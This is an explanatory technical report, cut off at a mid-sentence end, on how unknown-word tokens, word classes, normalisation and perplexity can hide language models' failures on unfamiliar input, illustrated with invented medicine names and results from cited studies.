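# Whether coarse backoff of unseen inputs hides out-of-distribution failures in language models

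## What happens to a string a language model has not seen

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it assigns a probability to each possible next unit, and the product of these probabilities along a sentence is the probability of the sentence. In an example from the textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "blue" and "clear" are likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", but "refrigerator" is not. Large language models make these predictions with a neural network, and they get most of their abilities from training on this one task.

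Before a language model receives any text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Each token reaches the model as a number, which is its position in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary is finite, but people keep writing new strings, such as the names of new medicines, misspellings of old ones, and doses with unusual decimals. The tokenizer must represent all of these with entries from the vocabulary, and the model cannot recover any information the tokenizer discards.

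Developers fit a language model to a large sample of text, called the training data. The training distribution is the probability of each kind of text appearing in the source of that sample. Out-of-distribution input is of a kind that was absent from the training data or very rare in it. Jurafsky and Martin show how different two sources can be with small models built from Shakespeare and from the *Wall Street Journal*. Both sources are English, yet the sentences the models generate have nothing in common, and a model of one source is nearly useless for predicting the other.

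Out-of-distribution input includes more than out-of-vocabulary words, which are words with no entry in the vocabulary. The same chapter mentions tweets in African American English that contain "finna", a verb marking the immediate future, and "den" as a spelling of "then". A word list drawn from newspapers would probably lack "finna", so a tokenizer could flag it as unknown. The list would contain "den" as the home of a fox, so a check against the vocabulary would miss the tweet's use of the word, even though it is as unfamiliar as "finna".

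### Two meanings of backoff

Engineers use the word "backoff" for two operations, only one of which alters the input. The older use concerns context. *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data for the Language Model Component* (Katz, 1987) deals with n-gram models for speech recognition, which predict a word from the one or two words before it by counting how often each sequence occurred in a body of text. Most possible sequences never occur in any given text, so plain counting gives them a probability of zero.

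Katz's remedy was to shave a little off the counts of the sequences that did occur and to hand the freed probability to the ones that did not, in proportion to how likely each word is after a shorter context. For three words, where C is a count:

P(w₃ | w₁w₂) = d · C(w₁w₂w₃) / C(w₁w₂), if the three words occurred together in training

P(w₃ | w₁w₂) = α(w₁w₂) · P(w₃ | w₂), if they did not

The discount d is below 1 for small counts. Katz did not discount counts above about five because he considered them reliable enough. The weight α makes the probabilities add up to 1. It equals the probability freed by discounting in the context w₁w₂, divided by the total probability that the shorter context gives to words never seen after w₁w₂. If the pair w₁w₂ is missing from the training text, the model uses P(w₃ | w₂) directly.

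An earlier draft of the textbook chapter, *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), lists the words that follow "denied the" in a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text: "allegations" five times, "speculation" twice, "rumors" once and "report" once. "Denied the offer" never occurs, so plain counting gives "offer" a probability of zero here. The remaining figures are made up for illustration. Suppose discounting reduces the nine occurrences to 7.2, which frees 1.8/9, or 0.2, of the probability. Suppose also that after "the" alone, the four listed words have a combined probability of 0.02 and "offer" has 0.001. The backoff weight α is then 0.2/(1 − 0.02), or about 0.204, and "offer" after "denied the" gets a probability of 0.204 × 0.001, or roughly 0.0002, instead of zero.

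Katz's rule shortens the context but leaves the word "offer" unchanged. The model can still distinguish "offer" from "loan" because each has its own count after "the". The rule doesn't help with a word that never appears in the training text, because that word's count is zero however short the context.

When a language model has not seen a string, the front end has to replace it with something more general that appeared in the model's training data: a catch-all token, a class such as "number", a neutral word, or smaller pieces. This report calls this "coarse backoff", which is not an established term. Whether it hides failures depends on how much of the string the replacement preserves.

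*Combination of Word-Based and Category-Based Language Models* (Niesler and Woodland, 1996) describes a model that falls between the two operations. It uses word sequences where the evidence is good and otherwise backs off to sequences of parts of speech, such as noun or verb. On a corpus of about one million words, this predicted held-out text much better than a standard three-word model, but the gain was slight on 37 million words of newspaper text. Coarse categories help most where data are scarce, which is also where unfamiliar input turns up. The model still produces a probability for a particular word and uses the categories only to help estimate it, whereas a front end that passes on the category in place of the word loses the word itself.

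### One medicine name through four front ends

The prescription lines "Zorvaquil 37.5 mg" and "Zorvaquin 3.75 mg" name invented medicines and differ only in the last letter of the name and the position of the decimal point. In this example, "mg" was common in the training data, but neither the names nor the numbers occurred there. The subword split below is illustrative, and a real tokenizer might split the lines differently. An underscore marks a space.

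| Front end | "Zorvaquil 37.5 mg" becomes | "Zorvaquin 3.75 mg" becomes | Name and dose recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words with an unknown token | UNK, UNK, mg | UNK, UNK, mg | No |
| Word classes | NAME, NUMBER, mg | NAME, NUMBER, mg | No |
| Subwords | Zor, va, quil, _37, ., 5, _mg | Zor, va, quin, _3, ., 75, _mg | Yes |
| Bytes | 90 111 114 118 97 113 117 105 108 32 51 55 46 53 32 109 103 | 90 111 114 118 97 113 117 105 110 32 51 46 55 53 32 109 103 | Yes |

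The whole-word front end uses an unknown token, UNK, for every word outside the vocabulary. In the usual method, described in Jurafsky and Martin's 2024 draft, the developer fixes a word list in advance, converts every other word in the training text to UNK, and then estimates the probability of UNK from its counts, as for any ordinary word. Because UNK appears in many contexts during training, the model need not assign an unusually low probability to a line with two UNKs, even if one of them replaces the name of a new medicine.

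Word classes keep more information. NAME followed by NUMBER and "mg" shows that the string is probably a dose of something. That is enough for some purposes, such as finding the prescriptions in a pile of letters, but it is useless for checking the dose.

A subword tokenizer, whose tokens may be whole words or pieces of words, preserves the medicine name as a sequence of familiar fragments, provided that every character in the string has its own vocabulary entry and the tokenizer has not altered the text first. *Between words and characters* (Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2021), a history of the subject, points out that most tokenizers do alter the text, for example by merging different kinds of white space, and so are not strictly reversible. These changes usually leave the medicine name intact, though lower-casing or removing accents would damage some names.

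Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. An unaccented letter takes one byte, so the two names differ in only one byte, 108 versus 110. The two doses contain the same four bytes in a different order.

*The Foundations of Tokenization* (Gastaldi, Terilla and colleagues, 2024) treats a tokenizer as a pair of maps, an encoder from character strings to token sequences and a decoder that goes back. If the encoder is deterministic, a decoder can recover every original string only if no two strings share a token sequence, in which case the encoding is lossless. If two strings share a token sequence, the encoding is lossy, and any decoder must return the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one.

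Like the decoder, the model computes its output from the code, so if "Zorvaquil 37.5 mg" and "Zorvaquin 3.75 mg" have the same code in the same context, they lead to the same output probabilities. Neither more training nor a bigger network will separate them. Only a component that still has the original text can tell them apart. With a lossless mapping, the last letter of the name reaches the model, but whether the model uses it properly has to be tested by experiment.

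### From words to subwords to bytes

Researchers adopted these front ends roughly in the order of the table, with word classes as a side branch. Words came first because linguists and readers think in words. Mielke and colleagues give three reasons for dissatisfaction with the unknown token. First, a system that generates text should not output UNK. Second, new words often carry the meaning of a passage and recur within it, but a model that receives only UNK can't learn from them. Third, languages that build words freely out of stems and endings have too many rare words to discard.

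Subwords answered all three complaints. Researchers had tried them in language modelling by 2012, but the change came in 2016, when Sennrich and colleagues adapted a data-compression method, byte-pair encoding, to machine translation. Gastaldi and colleagues likewise give out-of-vocabulary words as the reason for the move. A gap remained, since a subword vocabulary built from characters still fails on a character it lacks. Building it from bytes closes the gap, because every digital text is a sequence of bytes already. GPT-2, a model of 2019, used byte-pair encoding over bytes, and ByT5, of 2021, dropped the merging and read bytes one by one. (This is the order in which the methods became prominent. Neural models that processed single characters existed in the 1990s.)

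The literature uses the terms "open" and "closed" vocabulary inconsistently. Mielke and colleagues call a word model with an unknown token closed, because it cannot produce a new word. In Jurafsky and Martin's 2024 draft, adding an unknown token is a way to make a system open, and subword models are closed because every token they can encounter is already in the vocabulary. According to the 2026 version, the advantage of subwords is that the test set "can never contain unseen tokens". That is true, but a *sequence* of tokens, such as "Zor, va, quil", can still be new.

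### Perplexity

The usual score for a language model is perplexity: the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a test text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

which equals the probability of the whole text raised to the power −1/N. Lower is better.

Jurafsky and Martin's 2026 version uses a language of three words, "red", "green" and "blue", and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3, as if it were choosing among three equally likely words each time. A model that gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, and its perplexity is 0.04096 to the power −1/5, or 1.89. The second model's perplexity is lower because it does better on the four "red" tokens, even though it does much worse on "blue", the one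 rare token in the text, giving it a probability of 0.1 against the first model's 0.33.

The same chapter reports perplexities on *Wall Street Journal* text of 962 for a model that ignores context, 170 for one that uses the preceding word and 109 for one that uses the preceding two. Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) illustrates why with models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over V tokens. Such a model has an average loss of log V, so its perplexity is V, which is 256 if it reads bytes and 50,000 if it has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

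### Where a failure becomes hidden

A hidden failure is wrong behaviour on unfamiliar input that barely changes the reported score or the system's monitoring signal. It can arise in the mapping, the score or the test set.

A mapping hides a failure when it discards a difference that changes the correct output. Suppose a model screens prescriptions, and Zorvaquil 37.5 mg is an ordinary dose while Zorvaquin 3.75 mg is a dangerous one. The whole-word front end turns both into UNK, UNK, mg. If the prescriptions are otherwise identical, the model must pass both or stop both, so it gets one wrong. Its confidence is also the same for both, so a monitor that flags low confidence cannot distinguish the error from the correct decision.

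An evaluation can count a coarse answer as correct. The test text normally passes through the same tokenizer as the training text, which replaces "Zorvaquil" with UNK. The correct answer is then UNK, and a model that predicts it gets full credit without naming any medicine. Jurafsky and Martin's 2024 draft warns that a model can reach a low perplexity by using a small vocabulary and giving the unknown word a high probability. Mielke and colleagues similarly point out that with irreversible tokenizers in general, one code may stand for many original strings, which inflates the probabilities that the model appears to give to real text. Some corrections divide the probability of UNK among the words it could stand for.

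The test set may also contain too few unfamiliar cases for anyone to notice that the model fails on them. Jurafsky and Martin rightly advise drawing the test set from the kind of language the model will be used on, but such a sample will contain few rare cases. If 20 prescriptions in a test set of 10,000 have a new medicine in them and the model gets all 20 wrong, its accuracy drops by only 0.2 percentage points. The drop would be the same for a model with a lossless front end, such as one that reads bytes, if it received every letter of the new names and still misjudged them all.

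## Mappings that discard the original string

Some lossy front ends erase everything about an unfamiliar word except its position, while others only remove accents. The harm depends on which strings each rule merges.

### A single unknown token

The coarsest rule replaces every unknown word with the same UNK token. The model still receives the surrounding words, but not the unknown word's spelling, length, or capitalization. If a text contains two unknown words, the model also can't tell whether they are the same word.

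A model can learn to handle UNK only if the symbol occurs in its training text. *Introducing Rhetorical Parallelism Detection* (2023) describes two common ways to put it there. One is to replace every word that occurs fewer than k times with UNK. The other is to randomly replace words that occur only once with UNK during training. The paper's system uses the random method and calculates the replacement probability from the number of words that occur exactly once and the number that occur exactly twice.

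The frequency cut-off for treating a word as unknown affects accuracy. In *Handling Unknown Words in Statistical Latent-Variable Parsing Models*, Attia, Foster and colleagues (2010) trained a parser, a program that finds the grammatical structure of a sentence, after replacing every word that occurred n or fewer times in the training data with a single symbol. They tried n = 1, 5 and 10. Raising n from 1 to 10 lowered the F-score by 2.6 points in Arabic, 2.4 in French and 1.0 in English. (The F-score combines the share of correct phrases that the parser found with the share of its proposed phrases that were correct.) At n = 10, about a fifth of the words in the held-out Arabic and French texts counted as unknown, including words for which the parser had good evidence. For example, if "restructuring" occurs ten times in training, always as the same verb form, a cut-off of ten discards that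 information.

### Unknown classes

Attia and colleagues use a toy grammar to show the weakness of representing all unknown words with a single symbol. The symbol accounts for 4 of the grammar's 24 adjectives (a probability of 0.17), 3 of its 153 past-tense verbs (0.02) and 1 of its 201 plural nouns. If the parser meets "The shares recovered" and has never seen "recovered", it therefore favours the adjective over the past-tense verb, whatever the word looks like.

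Their alternative keeps the word's ending. The rare verbs "reoriented" and "latched" become UNK-ed, and the rare adjective "centrist" becomes UNK-ist. "Recovered" also becomes UNK-ed, which in this grammar can only be a past-tense verb. The mapping discards the stem and most of the meaning, since the parser has one symbol for reorienting, latching and recovering.

For English, Attia and colleagues took their classes from the Berkeley parser. These classes record whether a word contains a digit or a hyphen, whether it starts with a capital, and whether it has one of ten endings, such as -ing, -ly or -al. Zorvaquil and Zorvaquin get the same class because both start with a capital and neither has a listed ending.

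Eisner's *An Empirical Comparison of Probability Models for Dependency Grammar*, a technical report supplementing his 1996 conference paper, uses a different rule. An unknown word that ends in a digit becomes MORPH-NUM. Any other unknown word becomes MORPH plus its last two letters if it has six or more characters, and MORPH-SHORT if it has fewer. The replacement symbol also keeps information about capitals. Zorvaquil becomes MORPH-IL and Zorvaquin becomes MORPH-IN, so the parser can distinguish them, but it cannot distinguish Zorvaquil from any other long, capitalised, unknown name ending in -il. The doses 37.5 and 3.75 both become MORPH-NUM.

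Klein, Andrew and colleagues call such a code an equivalence class in *Class EnglishUnknownWordModel*, the documentation for part of the Stanford parser. The parser cannot distinguish between unknown words in the same class. It offers five ways of assigning classes, one of which combines a word's last two characters with a simple classification of its capitalization. Another parser, discodop, has a second fallback that maps words whose class never occurred in training to a catch-all unknown symbol.

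The length of the ending need not be fixed. *Handling Sparse Data by Successive Abstraction*, a 1996 paper on guessing the part of speech of unknown words, starts from the full spelling and drops letters from the front until some training words share the remaining ending. If no letters remain, the estimate is the overall frequency of each part of speech. Katz's backoff is similar but shortens the context instead of the word's spelling. *TnT*, a part-of-speech tagger from 2000, also uses endings. In its *Wall Street Journal* data, 98% of the words ending in -able are adjectives. The tagger collects these statistics only from rare words, because an unknown word is probably rare too.

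### One symbol for all numerals

A fixed vocabulary can include only a few of the numerals people write. *Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) compares a sentence that gives a man's height as 1.75 metres with one that gives it as 999.999 metres. A model should rate the first as far more plausible, but if neither numeral is in the vocabulary, the model receives the same input for both.

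Numerals are unusually likely to lose their original string in this kind of mapping. In the clinical records that Spithourakis and Riedel collected from the London Chest Hospital, numerals made up 4.3% of the running text but more than 40% of the distinct tokens. Their fixed-vocabulary models used separate unknown symbols for words and numerals, which preserved the fact that a number had appeared but discarded its size. Ordinary perplexity doesn't measure that loss.

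Before this, Spithourakis and Riedel removed thousands separators and leading zeros, which turned "2,000" into "2000" and "007" into "7". This is harmless for quantities, but it would merge two patient numbers that differ only in a leading zero.

*Context-Dependent Word Representation for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) replaces every run of digits, familiar or not, with a special symbol numbered by its order in the sentence. The system keeps a dictionary of the replacements outside the network. This suits translation, because a translator can usually copy "37.5" without knowing how large it is. But a program that checks doses needs the number's size, and the dictionary helps only if some component other than the model consults it.

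### Lower-casing, accents and Unicode

Normalisers rewrite text before the tokenizer splits it, and they treat familiar and unfamiliar words alike. Several deal with Unicode, the standard that numbers written characters and sometimes allows the same character to be stored in more than one way. The first four conversions below come from Hugging Face's *Normalizers*, the documentation of a widely used software library, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026). The last applies a common cleaning step to the earlier prescription example.

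| Operation | Conversion | Texts that become identical |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-casing | "Hello World" to "hello world" | "Polish" (from Poland) and "polish" (to shine) |
| Accent stripping | "café" to "cafe" | Spanish "papá" (dad) and "papa" (potato) |
| Canonical normalisation (NFC) | "e" plus a separate accent to "é" | Two ways of storing the same visible character |
| Compatibility normalisation (NFKC) | "i⁹" to "i9" | "10⁹" and "109" |
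| Deleting punctuation | "37.5" to "375" | "37.5", "3.75" and "375" |

Canonical normalisation is close to harmless, because the strings it merges should look and behave the same when displayed correctly. Compatibility normalisation also removes superscript formatting, circles around digits and special mathematical letter shapes. It converts "¼" into a one, a slash and a four, so "2¼ tablets" becomes "21/4 tablets", or twenty-one quarters. The Unicode Consortium says the compatibility forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", and in its FAQ describes them as most appropriate for restricted domains such as identifiers.

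These operations erase less than UNK does, but they leave less evidence of the change. An UNK at least shows that the input contained a word missing from the front end's vocabulary. Nothing in the string "papa" shows the model that the writer put an accent on it, and "papa" may be a familiar word. Hugging Face's library does record which part of the original text each token came from, as the company's *Components* explains, so a separate program can look up what the normaliser changed.

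### When decoded estimates stay correct

Gastaldi and colleagues describe how a lossy mapping affects a language model's probabilities even with unlimited training data. Let p\* be the true distribution of texts. The encoder τ and the decoder κ may each be random, with fixed probabilities for their possible outputs. A tokenizer is exact if encoding and then decoding returns every text unchanged.

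Developers train the model on codes, so at best its estimates approach the true distribution of codes, τp\*. An estimator is consistent if its estimate for each string converges to the true probability. The theorem says that if the estimates for codes are consistent, the decoded estimates are consistent for the original texts if and only if

κτp\* = p\*

Encoding and then decoding must give back the original distribution. If the estimates converge to τp\*, then putting them through the fixed decoder gives estimates that converge to κτp\*. A sequence has only one limit, so the decoded estimates converge to p\* exactly when κτp\* = p\*.

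Gastaldi and colleagues illustrate a failure with three texts, here labelled A, B and C. The encoder gives A one code and both B and C a second. The decoder returns B for the first code and C for the second.

| Text | True probability | Code | Probability after encoding and decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

The decoder mislabels code 1, but this is easy to fix. If it returns A instead, the probabilities become 0.2, 0 and 0.8. B and C also share code 2, so no decoder that always gives the same output for that code can get both right.

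A random decoder can restore the proportions. If it returns B half the time and C half the time for code 2, the decoded proportions are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the theorem's condition holds. Gastaldi and colleagues mention random decoding as a possible treatment for unknown symbols. But it doesn't reliably recover individual texts. B and C make up 80% of the texts, and the decoder picks the wrong one half the time, so 40% of all texts come back wrong.

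The repair also depends on B and C staying equally common. Suppose B falls to 0.1 in use and C rises to 0.7. Code 2 still has a probability of 0.8, so the stream of codes looks the same and the decoder still returns B and C equally often. Gastaldi and colleagues prove that only an exact tokenizer is consistent for every possible distribution of texts. This matters for out-of-distribution input because a mapping tuned to the old proportions is not guaranteed to be consistent under new ones.

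### A ceiling on accuracy

Many systems don't need to reproduce the text at all. They answer a question about it, and a lossy code limits how often the answer can be right. Let c be the code of the whole input, including the context, and let y be a possible answer. Then

best possible accuracy = Σ over c of [ the largest value, over y, of P(code is c and the correct answer is y) ]

If the model answers a code with y, it is right only on the inputs with that code for which y is correct, so its best choice is the answer that is most often correct for that code. Choosing at random among several answers can't do better, because it averages their success rates. Adding up the best results for all codes gives the ceiling on the model's accuracy. The figure from *TnT* is an example. If the code records only that a word ends in -able, and 98% of such words are adjectives, no tagger using only that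 code can label more than 98% of them correctly.

Suppose a hospital system receives "allergic to Zorvaquil, prescribed Zorvaquin; is it safe?" and its vocabulary contains no medicine names. The model sees every question of this form as "allergic to UNK, prescribed UNK; is it safe?" Suppose for simplicity that the prescription is safe whenever the two medicines differ and dangerous whenever they are the same. If they differ in 70% of cases, the model achieves its highest possible accuracy, 70%, by always answering "safe", which means it approves every dangerous prescription.

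The same model would score 100% on a test with only pairs of different medicines and 0% on a test with only identical pairs. Neither score measures whether the model can compare two medicines, because the information needed to compare them was discarded before the model received the question.

Keeping the last two letters, as Eisner did, raises the model's maximum accuracy. Suppose that 30 of 100 cases have the same medicine twice and 70 have different medicines, and that 50 of those 70 pairs have different endings. The model can correctly answer "safe" to those 50. Of the other 50 cases, whose endings match, 30 are dangerous and 20 are safe. If the proportions are the same for every ending, the best answer to all of these is "dangerous", which is right 30 times, so the maximum accuracy is now 80%. The gain in accuracy is modest, but the errors change completely, because the system now stops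 all 30 dangerous prescriptions and raises 20 false alarms.

A front end could also solve this particular problem without identifying either medicine. If it gave each distinct unknown word its own number, a repeated name would become UNK1 and UNK1, and two different names would become UNK1 and UNK2, which would raise the ceiling to 100%. Numbering the words by position would not help, because the first name would always be UNK1 and the second UNK2, even if they were the same.

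### A limit on detectors

Operators often add a detector that is supposed to flag unfamiliar input. If it reads only the codes, the mapping limits it as well. Let P(c) be the probability of code c among familiar inputs and Q(c) its probability among unfamiliar ones. Let d(c), between 0 and 1, be the probability that the detector flags code c. Its true-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags. The difference is

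true-positive rate − false-positive rate = Σ d(c) · [Q(c) − P(c)]

This sum is largest when the detector flags exactly the codes that are more common among unfamiliar inputs. Its maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of |Q(c) − P(c)| over all codes. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no code in common.

Encoding cannot increase this distance. Let p(x) and q(x) be the familiar and unfamiliar probabilities of an original text x. The difference between the two probabilities of a code c is the sum over all texts of τ(c | x) · [q(x) − p(x)], in which positive and negative terms can cancel. The absolute value of such a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values of its terms, and Gastaldi and colleagues use the corresponding inequality in proving one of their lemmas. Because the probabilities τ(c | x)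 for each text add up to 1, adding over all codes shows that the distance between the coded distributions is at most the distance between the original ones.

The drop in distance can be large. Suppose every unfamiliar prescription includes a new medicine and therefore contains UNK once coded. Because the vocabulary is small, 60% of the familiar prescriptions contain UNK too, and the coded lines are otherwise alike. The distance between the coded distributions is then 0.4. A detector that flags every UNK catches all the unfamiliar prescriptions but also flags 60% of the familiar ones. No detector using the same codes can achieve a gap larger than 0.4 between the share of unfamiliar prescriptions it flags and the share of familiar ones. A program with the original text and a list of the medicines in the familiar prescriptions would separate the two groups perfectly.

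In the allergy example, safe and dangerous prescriptions have the same code, so the distance between them is zero, and any detector flags equal shares of both. A model trained on a representative sample should still learn to give "safe" a probability of about 0.7, so a hospital that sends every answer below 0.9 to a pharmacist would catch the problem, but only by sending all of them. If the training cases, like the test cases, contained only different medicines, the model would learn to give "safe" a probability near 1, and the pharmacist would see none of the answers.

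### What the coarse code gains

To reach the ceiling, a model must have learned the most common correct answer for each code. Training provides no statistics for a code used only by an unseen word, but if the word shares a code with the rare words in its class, the model can use the statistics of all of them. A coarse code can therefore do better in practice despite its lower ceiling.

Attia and colleagues measured this by replacing their single unknown symbol with classes based on each word's form. At a cut-off of 1, the F-score rose by 1.9 points in Arabic, 1.6 in French and 0.3 in English. At a cut-off of 10, where many more words counted as unknown, the gains were 4.2, 3.0 and 1.0. Most of the benefit came from the first few distinctions. In Arabic, at a cut-off of 1, the F-score was 79.5 with one symbol, 80.8 with four (noun, verb, number and other) and 81.4 with twenty-one.

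Eisner's parser labeled each word's part of speech and linked the word to the one it depends on. Using a few surface features of the unknown words, his best model linked 87.5% of them correctly, against 90.0% of all words. There were only 248 unknown words, so the gap amounts to about six of them. The gap was larger for parts of speech, with 83.1% correct for unknown words and 94.0% overall.

How well a shared code represents unseen words depends largely on which words it is trained on. Eisner replaced each word with its class throughout the first article in which it appeared, so that the classes would represent new words instead of words in general. The parser learned that a short lower-case word appearing for the first time is usually a common noun, although short lower-case words in general are most often prepositions.

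Both studies tested grammar, where a word's form is strong evidence, as when the ending -ed suggests a verb. Form is much weaker evidence about a medicine. Eisner's code for Zorvaquil records a capitalised word ending in -il, which gives almost no information about what dose is safe.

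## How perplexity rewards predicting the unknown token

A model that receives UNK in place of a medicine's name has less information, yet its perplexity often improves because UNK also counts as the correct answer in the test text. The model only has to predict that some rare word comes next, which is easy after "The patient is allergic to", rather than pick the medicine's name out of many thousands of words.

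Suppose a test text has ten tokens. Seven are ordinary words, and the model gave each a probability of 0.01. The other three are unknown words, and in each of those positions the model gave UNK a probability of 0.3. Then

perplexity = exp( −[7 · ln 0.01 + 3 · ln 0.3] / 10 ) = exp(3.585) ≈ 36

On the seven ordinary words alone, the perplexity is 100. The three words that the model cannot name improve the score to 36.

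Now suppose UNK could stand for any of 50,000 words and the model has no reason to prefer one of them. Each word then gets a probability of 0.3/50,000, or 0.000006, and the perplexity rises to about 926, even though the model's predictions are the same in both calculations.

This is a problem for anyone who uses perplexity to detect unfamiliar text. If the model gives every word of the usual prescriptions a probability of 0.01, their perplexity is 100. A batch in which three words in ten are new medicines has a perplexity of 36, so the unfamiliar batch looks easier than the familiar one.

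Removing words from a finished model's vocabulary cannot raise its perplexity if UNK gets the sum of their probabilities and everything else stays the same. That sum is at least as large as the probability of any one removed word, so wherever a removed word occurs in the test text, the probability of the correct token, now UNK, rises or stays the same. Removing every word gives UNK a probability of 1 everywhere and the model a perplexity of 1, the best possible score.

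Ueberla (1994), in *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, described the same limit, in which a model with no training text has only the unknown symbol in its vocabulary and achieves a perplexity of 1. His own model, which predicted each word from the part of speech of the word before it, had a milder form of the problem and scored worse as he gave it more training text. It assigned every unknown word the same probability, about 0.09 after 50,000 words of training, which was more than it gave the average word in its vocabulary. So when more training text added a word to the vocabulary, that word's probability tended to fall.

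About 14% of the words in Ueberla's test text were unknown. The model's perplexity was about 260 when a single symbol stood for all unknown words, and about 46,000 when the model calculated the probability of each unknown word character by character. The geometric mean of the probabilities for unknown words was 0.074 with the single symbol and about 10⁻¹⁶ with the character-by-character calculation. Ueberla concluded that the two versions performed different tasks and that comparing their perplexities was meaningless.

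The distortion depends on how many words are unknown. Ueberla contrasts his small model with one that Brown and colleagues had trained on about 583 million words, with a vocabulary of roughly 293,000. Only about 1% of that model's test tokens were unknown. Those tokens contributed about 5% of the entropy, which is the logarithm of the perplexity, so treating unknown words more leniently could have lowered the entropy by at most 5%. A large vocabulary therefore keeps the distortion small on familiar text, but it grows again on text full of new names because more of the words are unknown.

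### Adjusted perplexity

Ueberla's correction divides the probability of UNK evenly among the words it could stand for. Let U be the list of those words and |U| its length. For an unknown word w,

P′(w | context) = P(UNK | context) / |U|

Known words keep their probabilities. Each unknown token now adds ln |U| to the total loss. If s of the n tokens in the test text are unknown, the average loss rises by (s/n) · ln |U|, and so

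adjusted perplexity = perplexity × |U|^(s/n)

In the ten-token example, the factor is 50,000 to the power 0.3, or about 25.7, which raises the perplexity from 36 to 926. If no token is unknown, the factor is 1, so the correction doesn't change the score of a model that spells out every word.

The division also makes the probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1. Without it, treating the 50,000 words as distinct outcomes gives each one the full 0.3 that belongs to UNK, and the total is about 15,000. With this correction, Ueberla's scores improved as he added training text.

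Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *A Neural Knowledge Language Model*, use the same formula under the name "unknown-penalized perplexity". They tested it on the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about film actors, which are full of names, dates and film titles. Their baseline was a recurrent neural network, a model that reads a text one word at a time and carries a summary of it forward. Their own model could also copy words from a list of facts about the actor, such as a birthplace or the name of a spouse. They trained both models with four vocabulary sizes and got these results on the test texts:

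| Vocabulary | Baseline, perplexity | Baseline, adjusted | Copying model, perplexity | Copying model, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 27.5 | 118.3 | 23.2 | 52.0 |
| 10,000 | 39.4 | 107.0 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| 20,000 | 59.3 | 108.3 | 34.7 | 49.2 |
| 40,000 | 86.4 | 116.9 | 43.6 | 52.7 |

The baseline's ordinary perplexity more than triples as its vocabulary grows, while its adjusted perplexity stays between 107 and 118. A developer choosing by ordinary perplexity would pick the 5,000-word vocabulary, even though the model with that vocabulary can produce the fewest people's names. The corpus had about 78,000 distinct words. Given that count and the two scores, the formula implies that about 13% of the test tokens were unknown with the smallest vocabulary and about 3% with the largest.

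Ordinary perplexity also understates what the copying model gains. With 5,000 words its perplexity is 16% lower than the baseline's, but its adjusted perplexity is 56% lower. The texts that the models generate show the difference plainly. From the opening words of an article about the actress Louise Allbritton, the baseline with 10,000 words continued with "a" and then little except UNKs and commas. The copying model wrote that she was born in Oklahoma and died there. (She died in Mexico, so being able to produce a name doesn't guarantee the right one.)

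Huang, Wan and colleagues (2020) showed in *CoTK*, a description of their software for evaluating text generators, that shrinking the vocabulary alone can improve a model's ordinary perplexity while worsening its adjusted perplexity. They trained a small recurrent network on image captions and cut its vocabulary in steps from 30,765 words to 1,900. Ordinary perplexity improved at every step, from 14.15 to 11.49. Adjusted perplexity stayed close to 14 down to a vocabulary of about 8,000 words, then worsened to 17.13 at the smallest vocabulary, the worst score of the series.

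BLEU, which counts the word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text, can also reward a model for writing UNK when the reference contains it. Huang and colleagues' software prevents this by ignoring every match that includes UNK.

### The assumed list and the even split

Adjusted perplexity depends on the length of the list U, which has no obvious cutoff. Ueberla counted the distinct unknown words in the test text, while Ahn and colleagues counted every word in their whole corpus that was missing from the vocabulary. In the ten-token example, Ueberla's rule gives a list of at most three words and an adjusted perplexity of 50, compared with 926 for a list of 50,000. Longer test texts produce longer lists, which narrows the gap, but the choice of rule still matters. When Ahn and colleagues tried a shorter list containing only the words in the known facts about each actor, the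 adjusted perplexity of the unchanged 5,000-word baseline fell from 118.3 to 48.9.

Two adjusted scores are therefore comparable only if the vocabulary and the list of unseen words together cover the same words in both cases. To help users check this, Huang and colleagues' software labels each perplexity with a code computed from the reference sentences and the combined word list. The code stays the same if the vocabulary changes but the combined list does not. Changing the tokenizer produces a different code, so the user knows not to compare the scores.

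The correction divides the probability of UNK only among words that occur in text somebody has already collected, which excludes the names of next year's medicines. This gives a model with UNK an advantage over one that spells words out, because the spelling model must also reserve some probability for strings that nobody has ever written.

The even split, which Ueberla himself called a "rough approximation", usually errs the other way and exaggerates the loss. Suppose the name of one popular new medicine makes up half of all the unknown tokens and the rest are spread evenly over the other 49,999 words. In a long text with the same mix as the example, a split that matched these proportions would give an adjusted perplexity of about 225, while the even split gives 926. The correction thus exaggerates the loss when a few unknown words are common and understates it when the list is too short,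 and the two errors need not cancel.

Neither version of the list shows which names the model handles badly. Swapping Zorvaquil and Zorvaquin throughout a test text leaves adjusted perplexity unchanged, because both words are UNK and get an equal share of its probability. The correction removes the reward for predicting UNK and adds a rough penalty for the missing names, but finding out how the model handles a particular name requires a different test.

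### Clinical numerals

Numerals make the distortion easier to see, since so many of them are unknown. In their study of records from the London Chest Hospital, Spithourakis and Riedel limited the vocabulary to the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Their ordinary model chose each numeral from that vocabulary and used an unknown symbol for the rest. Another model kept the same symbols but first decided whether a word or a numeral came next, and then chose from a separate list for each. A third model wrote numerals one digit at a time:

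P("37.5") = P(3) · P(7 | 3) · P(. | 37) · P(5 | 37.) · P(end | 37.5)

This model can produce any numeral and has no unknown symbol for them, though it still has one for words. The perplexities on the test records were:

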